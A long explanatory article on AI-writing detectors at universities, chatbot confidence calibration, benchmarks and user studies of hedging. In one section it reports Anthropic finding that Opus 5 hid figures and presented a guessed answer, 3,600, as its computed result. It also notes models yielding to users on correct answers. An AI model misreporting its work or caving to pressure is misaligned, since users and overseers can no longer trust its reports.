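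The other, a paramedic student, had a Turnitin score of 84%. The student sent the university dozens of pages of evidence and asked for more evidence in return. The university sent a copy of the essay, identical to the AI report but without the highlighting. It may have had no better evidence to send. A plagiarism detector can point to the copied source, but an AI detector can't cite anything a student could check or rebut. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports the same problem among professional writers who say that editors' detectors wrongly flagged their work.

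Turnitin warned on its website that its reports "may not always be accurate" and that universities shouldn't use them as the sole basis for action against a student. Nothing in Bergin's account suggests that ACU gave either student this warning or an error rate. Students told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence. In emails, integrity officers asked for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has stopped.

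It is unclear how much the warning affected decisions. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, said the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. Documents Bergin obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both could be true if the university dismissed such cases only once an investigator opened the file, months after the accusation.

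The scale is also in dispute. Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Broadley called these figures "substantially overstated", and said a quarter of referrals were dismissed and about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. The documents' figures leave only about 600 referrals unrelated to AI. If such cases made up half of confirmed breaches, as Broadley's account implies, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. So either the documents overstate the AI cases, or most referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach.

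On 12 March 2025, ACU (2025) told staff that it would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March. Lecturers could still report suspected AI use, but had to provide supporting evidence. According to Bergin, the university had found the tool ineffective and had known about problems with it for more than a year.

Other universities have dropped detectors too, though not always because of errors. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) cites new contract terms as the university's reason for deciding not to renew.

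### What an inquiry adds

Turnitin has consistently told critics that a score should start an inquiry, not settle it. In THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), the company puts its false positive rate below 1% for documents with more than 20% AI writing, a figure based partly on 800,000 texts from before GPT. Annie Chechitelli, its chief product officer, conceded that there is a real student behind each false positive and asked educators to use the score to start a "dialogue". Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* still describes the score as one data point for an educator who knows the student.

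If 80 of 89 flagged students used a chatbot, an instructor has good reason to investigate, but punishing all 89 would punish nine innocent people. Asking for evidence such as drafts can change the odds considerably. Suppose that 90% of honest students can produce convincing drafts, and that 10% of those who used a chatbot can fake them. About eight innocent students and eight guilty ones will then have drafts, so a flagged student with drafts is as likely to be innocent as guilty. Of the 73 or so without drafts, only about one is innocent.

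An instructor who gets the same result from a second detector has gained little extra evidence, because detectors evidently tend to misjudge the same writing. In the 2023 study, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, with an average rate of 61.3%, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most.

The advice also assumes that an inquiry does little harm, but Madeleine's did her considerable harm before it cleared her. According to Token Runner, hearing boards at Washington State found students "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases that reached them between 2023 and 2025, because the detector was the only evidence. Those students avoided a penalty but still had to go through a hearing.

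A university could avoid this by requiring other evidence before it accuses anyone, as Melbourne does. Its deputy vice-chancellor told Farrago, the student newspaper, that a Turnitin report alone is "not a sufficient basis" for an allegation, and that staff must consider additional evidence before reporting misconduct. But students, tutors and student advocates told the newspaper that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice.

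## How chatbots state confidence and how accurate it is

A chatbot usually answers in ordinary sentences, without the score that an AI-writing detector gives each essay. Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and the chatbot replies "30 days". The chatbot runs on a large language model, which builds text by repeatedly predicting what comes next and can produce a wrong deadline as fluently as a right one. Researchers estimate how reliable the reply is from the probabilities the model gives to words, the agreement among repeated answers, or the confidence the model states when asked.

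### Word probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer in that exact wording. If the model gives "30 days" 40%, "thirty days" 15% and "within 30 days" 10%, the reply "30 days" has a probability of 40%, although answers with that meaning total 65%. The probability also falls as an answer gets longer, so an answer of ten tokens at 95% each has a probability of only about 60%.

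A likely wording may also be false. If most of the web pages in the training data give the rule for another state, "30 days" will get a high probability even where the correct answer is 21 days. Most users can't see these probabilities, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often withhold them from outside developers too.

Anyone can measure agreement, by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers may vary. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues popularised in 2024, first groups the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. If a share *p* of the answers falls in each group, the entropy is

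*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If six of ten replies mean 30 days, three mean 21 and one means 14, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Without grouping replies by meaning, ten different phrasings of "30 days" would also score 2.30.

Agreement measures consistency, so a model that has learned the wrong deadline can repeat it ten times and get an entropy of zero. Answers can also disagree because the question leaves out a detail. The tenant didn't name a state, and different deadlines may be right in different states. Repeating every question multiplies the computation required.

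Stated confidence is the easiest to get, because the tenant only has to ask "how sure are you, as a percentage?" But the model produces the percentage the same way as the rest of its text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that the number may partly reflect how the question is worded. In small models, the percentage can be almost uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

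### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error is the usual summary of how far stated confidence differs from results. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a bin and *n* is the total. Suppose a chatbot states 90% confidence for 100 answers, of which 72 are right, and 60% for another 100, of which 58 are right. The gaps are 18 and 2 points, and the error is (18 + 2)/2 = 10 percentage points.

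This chatbot was right 130 times out of 200, or 65%. If it had stated 65% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but users would have had no way to tell its better answers from its worse ones. Its actual error was 10 points, but its stated confidence gave users a weak hint about which answers to trust, because those marked 90% were right more often than those marked 60%.

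The Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, rewards discrimination as well as calibration:

| What the chatbot states | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 10 points | 0.239 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.228 |
| 72% and 58% | 0 | 0.223 |

The last row is the best on both measures, and a developer could get from the first row to the last by relabelling the two confidence levels to match past results. The gains are small because the answers marked 90% and those marked 60% did not differ much in how often they were correct.

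Calibration error is an average, so it can hide opposite mistakes. If a chatbot is overconfident about tenancy law and underconfident about history, there may be no gap between its average stated confidence and its accuracy in a bin that mixes the two subjects.

### The effect of training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its word probabilities are often well calibrated. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train it to give answers that people prefer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that this second stage encourages the model to put most of its probability on the preferred answer, which can make it overconfident.

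They tested whether stated confidence was any better, using 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model:

| Questions | Agreement among ten answers | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, after offering four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
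| Science exams | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

(It is unclear whether the researchers squared the gaps, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for reading as percentage points.)

For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, this result compares stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers, although people often cite it as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than word probabilities. The companies didn't release the word probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and grouping answers with the same meaning. Agreement did worst on the questions about misconceptions, as one would expect if a model repeats a popular error every time.

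Stated confidence wasn't always better than agreement. On the science questions, Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, had an error of 0.265 with stated confidence and 0.216 with agreement. The advantage of stated confidence also lay more in how closely the figures matched actual accuracy than in how well they ranked the answers. When the researchers kept only GPT-4's most confident trivia answers, agreement picked out the correct ones slightly better than stated confidence did.

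Chatbots usually stated their confidence more accurately when asked to give several possible answers before a probability, as people do when asked to consider the opposite view. Reasoning step by step before stating their confidence didn't help.

The study also tested verbal confidence by having GPT-4 choose phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. With these numbers, GPT-4's calibration error on the misconceptions was 0.241. The error fell to 0.082 when they instead set each phrase's number to GPT-4's accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase. The phrases therefore carried some information, but someone who gave them their everyday meaning would have misjudged how often GPT-4 was right.

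### Why guessing pays

In 2025, Kalai and co-authors at OpenAI and elsewhere argued that the usual way of grading models encourages confident errors. According to BrainAI Pro's summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, so guessing can raise a model's score while also increasing its errors.

The arithmetic is simple. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so guessing pays only when

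*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%, and a nine-point penalty raises it to 90%. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking. Someone settling a bet in a pub loses little, while a tenant who misses a legal deadline may lose the deposit.

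### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Later benchmarks have adopted such penalties. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models' factual knowledge in fields including law, health and business, without letting them search the web. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for declining to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared, its publisher, Artificial Analysis (2025), reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. In April 2026 it listed a top score of 33, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At the start of November, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. The real improvement is probably larger, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

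Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Carbon's was 11%. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. The rest of this comparison follows from those figures and the definitions:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
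| Declined or only partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Right, when it gave a definite answer | about 93% | about 76% |
| Net score if an error costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Net score if an error costs 3 points | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Users who can easily check answers might prefer it, but Carbon would be far better for those who can't, if a wrong answer does them three times as much harm as a right one does good. The official scores differ by only eight points, but they use a penalty for wrong answers that few people would choose for a medical or legal question.

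A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the November results, at 4%, but its net score was below 46, so it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly.

Anthropic's own results show that a model's net score can improve even when it gives more wrong answers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, reports a net score of 0.49 on the benchmark's public questions, where 1 is perfect. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, reports a net score of 0.57. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net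 score was about the same.

The rates are much lower for everyday questions. In OpenAI's tests of its older GPT-5.2 model on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error, according to AIgazine. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI instead used real conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models, chosen because they were difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same conversations, and warns that the rates don't apply to normal use. The card's two measures count errors but don't show whether the model was less confident when it was wrong.

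Monperrus (2026), a researcher in Stockholm, asked 29 models about his own life and checked the answers against what he knew. Several models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person, and a researcher who publishes has probably left more traces online than most people.

### Calibration by type of question

ConfidenceBench measures stated confidence more directly. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues reported results for 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions, with 50 in each of four categories:

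- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
- Precise arithmetic, in which a single slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model chose one of four answers and gave the probability that its answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. One of them, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, but would have scored 0.25 if it had stated 50% every time.

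Calibration depended heavily on the type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on arithmetic. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup, where its confidence was usually either close to 25% or above 80%. The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating about 25% confidence but answering correctly far more often, presumably because some options were more plausible than others.

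Those questions are somewhat like the ones people ask about their own lives, where the answer may depend on things the model can't observe. It's reassuring that good models lowered their confidence on them. But the format made this easier than it would be in a conversation, where nobody lists four options or mentions that a guess has a 25% chance of being right.

The researchers treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence in every answer. With the confidence figures it actually gave, it scored 0.103. A volunteer who took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time. Stating the same confidence for every answer would have given the volunteer 0.208, but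 the volunteer scored 0.105. The volunteer was less accurate than the model but apparently much better at recognising which answers were doubtful, though one person is too few to represent people in general.

Larger models usually had lower (better) Brier scores than smaller ones from the same developer. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

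Most refusals on the word-lookup questions came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, whether or not they knew the answer, so a user can't treat every refusal as a sign of uncertainty. Similarly, a missing Zestimate doesn't necessarily mean that Zillow's model was unsure.

The newest models may be least reliable on harder judgements, which have no answer key. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which biology experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to the report, the model was highly capable of reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

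### Confident answers from an unsure model

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the confidence shown in its reasoning. Anthropic used software to review more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer that its own reasoning had treated as doubtful. In one later test, the model calculated 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It guessed that the expected answer was 3,600, left out the figures that would have revealed the mismatch, and presented 3,600 as the result. Anthropic saw misleading answers this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

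People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made overconfident and unsupported claims, often followed by theatrical retractions. Yet the model scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's test of overconfidence, which checks whether a model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar computer command. That test is evidently too narrow to predict how confidently a model will answer other kinds of questions, for example about tenancy law. Anthropic plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

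Some researchers have looked for a more accurate signal in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated information about whether they are right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. The researchers represented each signal as a direction in the internal activity. The similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means that they coincide and 0 means that they are unrelated. Adjusting the activity as the model wrote brought its stated confidence closer to the internal estimate, which substantially reduced calibration error.

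Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, are more cautious about internal signals. Researchers usually find these signals by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to sort statements into true and false. A probe with only these two categories has to label a statement true or false even when the model has no information about it, as with a statement that places the invented city of Staakess in the invented country of Marbate. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe doesn't work.

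Across 16 open models, common probes didn't transfer reliably between settings and sometimes did worse than asking the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added a "neither" category and used conformal prediction to turn the scores into prediction sets. The conflict with the more optimistic paper isn't settled, but a probe that works on the questions used to build it needs testing on other subjects before anyone shows its output to the public. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals.

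### Training models to state honest confidence

A developer can reward a model for its confidence as well as its answer. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the stated confidence. One possible reward combines accuracy with the Brier score:

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

When the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% confidence, 0.27 for 90%, and 0.20 for 100%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its expected reward. The first term, which rewards correctness, is necessary because a model rewarded only for a low Brier score could get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, the expected reward for stating an honest figure is the square of the chance of being right, so the model also increases its expected reward by finding an answer that is more likely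 to be right.

Much recent training rewards models only for correct answers. Models learn to reason by attempting mathematics or programming problems that software can check, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

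Several groups are working on alternatives. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites ConfTuner, a method for training models to express their confidence in words, and a paper on restoring calibration in models that learn from checkable problems, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. Another approach is to measure how much a model's repeated answers agree, then train the model to state that level of agreement, so that users don't have to ask the same question many times. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that its planned attempt to do this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, failed. The researchers got the method to work only with changes they made after seeing the results, which is weaker evidence than a success they had predicted.

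Even a training method that works may make a model's stated confidence more accurate only on the kinds of question it practised on. Developers can check millions of sums automatically, but they have no comparable supply of verified answers about a particular tenant's deposit. Longer conversations are a further difficulty, because a model may abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) argues in its title that calibrating for a single exchange isn't enough. Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave way to users on points it had recognised as wrong more often than two of the company's other recent models, though less often than the rest.

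### Marking individual claims

A single confidence figure is a poor summary of a long reply. Suppose the tenant gets eight claims, about the deadline, the permitted deductions, the form of notice and so on, and each has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is only 66%, and the tenant can't tell from either figure which claim to check.

To mark individual claims, software has to split the reply into statements and estimate how reliable each one is. It can ask the model for the probability that each statement is true, or generate several more replies and count how many support the statement. The second method has the same weakness as checking whether short answers agree, because a false claim may appear in every reply. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* cites work that uses reinforcement learning to make the confidence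 that models state in long answers more accurate.

Internal signals could make the marking more precise. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until the word "Latvia". Their probe measures the signal there, whereas most probes measure it only at the end of the sentence and can miss it. A display that used such a probe could highlight the doubtful word. The experiment with AI-written code suggested that highlighting what is likely to be wrong may help people more than highlighting what the model gave a low probability.

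In September 2023, Google gave its Bard chatbot, since renamed Gemini, a button for double-checking replies. The button highlighted statements in one colour if Google Search found similar content and in another if it found conflicting content or none. The check measured agreement with web pages, so it could catch an invented fact but might also confirm a common mistake.

The published evaluations mostly test models rather than apps, so they don't establish which chatbots now show users a signal of this kind. Anthropic, for example, explains that its assessment of Opus 5 focused largely on the model and not on products such as the Claude app. The tenant can still ask any chatbot for several possible deadlines and a probability for each. This approach reduced GPT-4's calibration error on the harder questions in 2023. The percentages will still be stated confidence, and nobody will have checked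 how accurate they are on tenants' questions from that state.

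## How people respond to a chatbot's stated confidence

When a chatbot tells a tenant "30 days", it usually gives no percentage for how likely the answer is to be right, so the tenant has to judge that from the wording. People do this poorly because chatbots tend to sound about equally sure whether the model's confidence is high or low.

### What readers infer from the prose

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. In their first experiment, 122 paid participants each read 40 questions with a chatbot's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers to exam questions came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both already old, and the answers to trivia questions came from GPT-4o mini. Participants never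 saw the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its word probabilities.

The models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia. The readers' estimates had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, not much better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Readers also overestimated the answers' accuracy. The researchers had picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so only 50 to 63% of the answers were right. On easier questions, the readers' high estimates would have been closer to the truth, but nothing suggests the readers would have been better at spotting errors.

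A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations, which opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct closely followed these cues. Readers also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations (typically about 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

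Chatbots write long explanations by default, so this bias probably affects how people judge most of the answers they read. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be partly responsible, because the people who rate answers prefer detailed ones. They also suggest that once a model has selected an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer, but they tested neither idea.

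The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the cases in which a volunteer happened to have read "not sure" about a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" about a medium-confidence one or "sure" about a high-confidence one. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better, for all three models. This was a simulation, since no volunteer used a chatbot whose wording was reliable throughout. Someone who did might learn to trust the wording and so benefit more.

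In the exam experiments, matching the chatbot's wording to its confidence improved the volunteers' estimates of whether it was right, but didn't make their own answers to the questions more accurate. They gave the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure" is in a stronger position because they can look up the state's rule.

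### "I'm not sure, but"

The exact phrase a chatbot uses to state its confidence makes a large difference to how often people rely on its answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure for the neutral "I would answer it's" was also 68%, so a mild claim of confidence did not increase reliance. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance.

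Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional search engine, and all could use any source they liked to find or check an answer. The researchers had collected the search engine's answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

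The first-person hedge worked better than the impersonal one. People who saw it agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges, and their accuracy was 72.8% instead of 63.9%. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. But people with no AI were at least as accurate as any other group, at 74.2%. Nearly all of them searched the internet, which people who saw the AI's answers seldom did.

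An exploratory analysis shows how often people were right, depending on whether the AI was:

| What people saw | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
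| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People in the group that saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" on some answers caught more errors even in the answers without a hedge. The hedges apparently made them more careful about the rest, though the estimates come from separate statistical models and are only roughly comparable.

The researchers inserted the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Hedging still helped because so many of the answers were wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Random hedging with that wording therefore improves accuracy overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is about 43%. Today's best chatbots are wrong less often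 than that on most everyday questions, so their hedges would help only if they fell mainly on wrong answers.

The phrase that worked best also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges, so a company that wants people to come back has a reason not to use the phrase. Most readers took the hedges to mean that the system was having trouble with the question, but a few discounted them, suspecting that they were there to protect the system's maker from liability or to make the system seem human. A tenant who takes "I'm not sure" as a legal precaution has little reason to look up the rule.

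### What people take "85% confident" to mean

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used chatbots at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during an interview.

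These readings lead to different behaviour. A tenant who takes "85%" as the chance that a deadline is right should check the deadline before relying on it, but checking will seem pointless to one who thinks the chatbot has verified it. Eight young people are too few to establish how common each reading is, but their different readings show that a bare percentage needs an explanation.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health questions, 77% about legal questions and 59% about everyday ones. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways people checked an answer. They were more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources.

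In the third part of the study, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about the care of a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and some of the errors were serious. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams, five times the correct one. Some people saw no signal of confidence. Others saw a confidence label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons together with wording that sounded sure or unsure. The researchers invented the confidence levels and assigned high and low ones to both right and wrong answers.

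On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers 3.77 when the signal showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The invented signal thus affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Medical answers got slightly lower ratings than the others. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals also had less effect on how people judged medical answers, but the interaction between topic and confidence was not significant for perceived accuracy.

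The kind of signal also mattered little. Labels produced the highest trust and percentages the lowest, but the difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations, and often neither differed from showing no signal. Most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. Trust may have been lower with percentages because a figure like 85% makes the 15% chance of error explicit, which a label like "high confidence" doesn't do.

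Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The differences between signals disappeared. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. It fell further among people who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that people quickly lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it err. These people had also started with a better opinion of the chatbot, which may explain part of the larger fall.

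The signals understandably stopped mattering once people learned that the answer was right, because they no longer needed an estimate. Outside an experiment, the tenant may not learn whether the answer is right until the deposit is overdue. People saw only one screenshot, so they had no basis for giving a chatbot credit for honest doubt. A fairer test would show them dozens of answers, so that they could learn whether errors were more common when confidence was low. They also had nothing to decide, which may be why all the effects were small. Four of the six researchers did this work at Meta, which runs its own chatbot.

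### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

One percentage for a long answer doesn't tell the reader which part to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 volunteers eight hard medical questions, with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

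- Whole answer: a bar with the percentage that the model stated for its answer.
- Reasoning steps: a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage that the researchers derived from the model's own figures.
- Words: red shading behind words to which the model had given a low probability.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy of final answers |
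|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display made people more accurate. The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance would produce, though groups of 48 may have been too small to reveal a small benefit. Shading the doubtful words raised agreement with the AI by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. People may have agreed more because most words had little or no shading, which could make the whole answer look sound. Word probabilities also measure doubt about wording, not just facts, and this kind of highlighting had already failed to help programmers working with AI-written code.

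People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked answers less often. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without consulting other sources. This saved effort without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But these people were relying on the model's own uncertainty estimates instead of outside evidence, and if the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the diagram will show high confidence too.

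The three displays differed in method, appearance and level of detail, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The researchers accepted this because each level of detail normally comes with its own method. They also left the model's scores unadjusted, including high confidence in wrong answers. The results therefore describe how people use the imperfect signals of one older, small model, and better signals might have helped more. The volunteers all had degrees and some familiarity with data analysis, so the public would probably find the diagram harder.

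### A warning on every answer

Most chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning has more effect. They divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of chatbots. The cards covered risks either in general or for health questions, with or without an explanation of how the technology causes them. Everyone then viewed the same five ready-made conversations, on subjects including diabetes, loneliness and arthritis.

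The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, there is about a 62% chance that someone who read the cards would trust chatbots less than someone who saw only the disclaimer. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. But overall, people who read the cards were no surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer, card readers who knew more about AI felt more confident in that decision, and those who were less fond of analytical thinking felt less confident.

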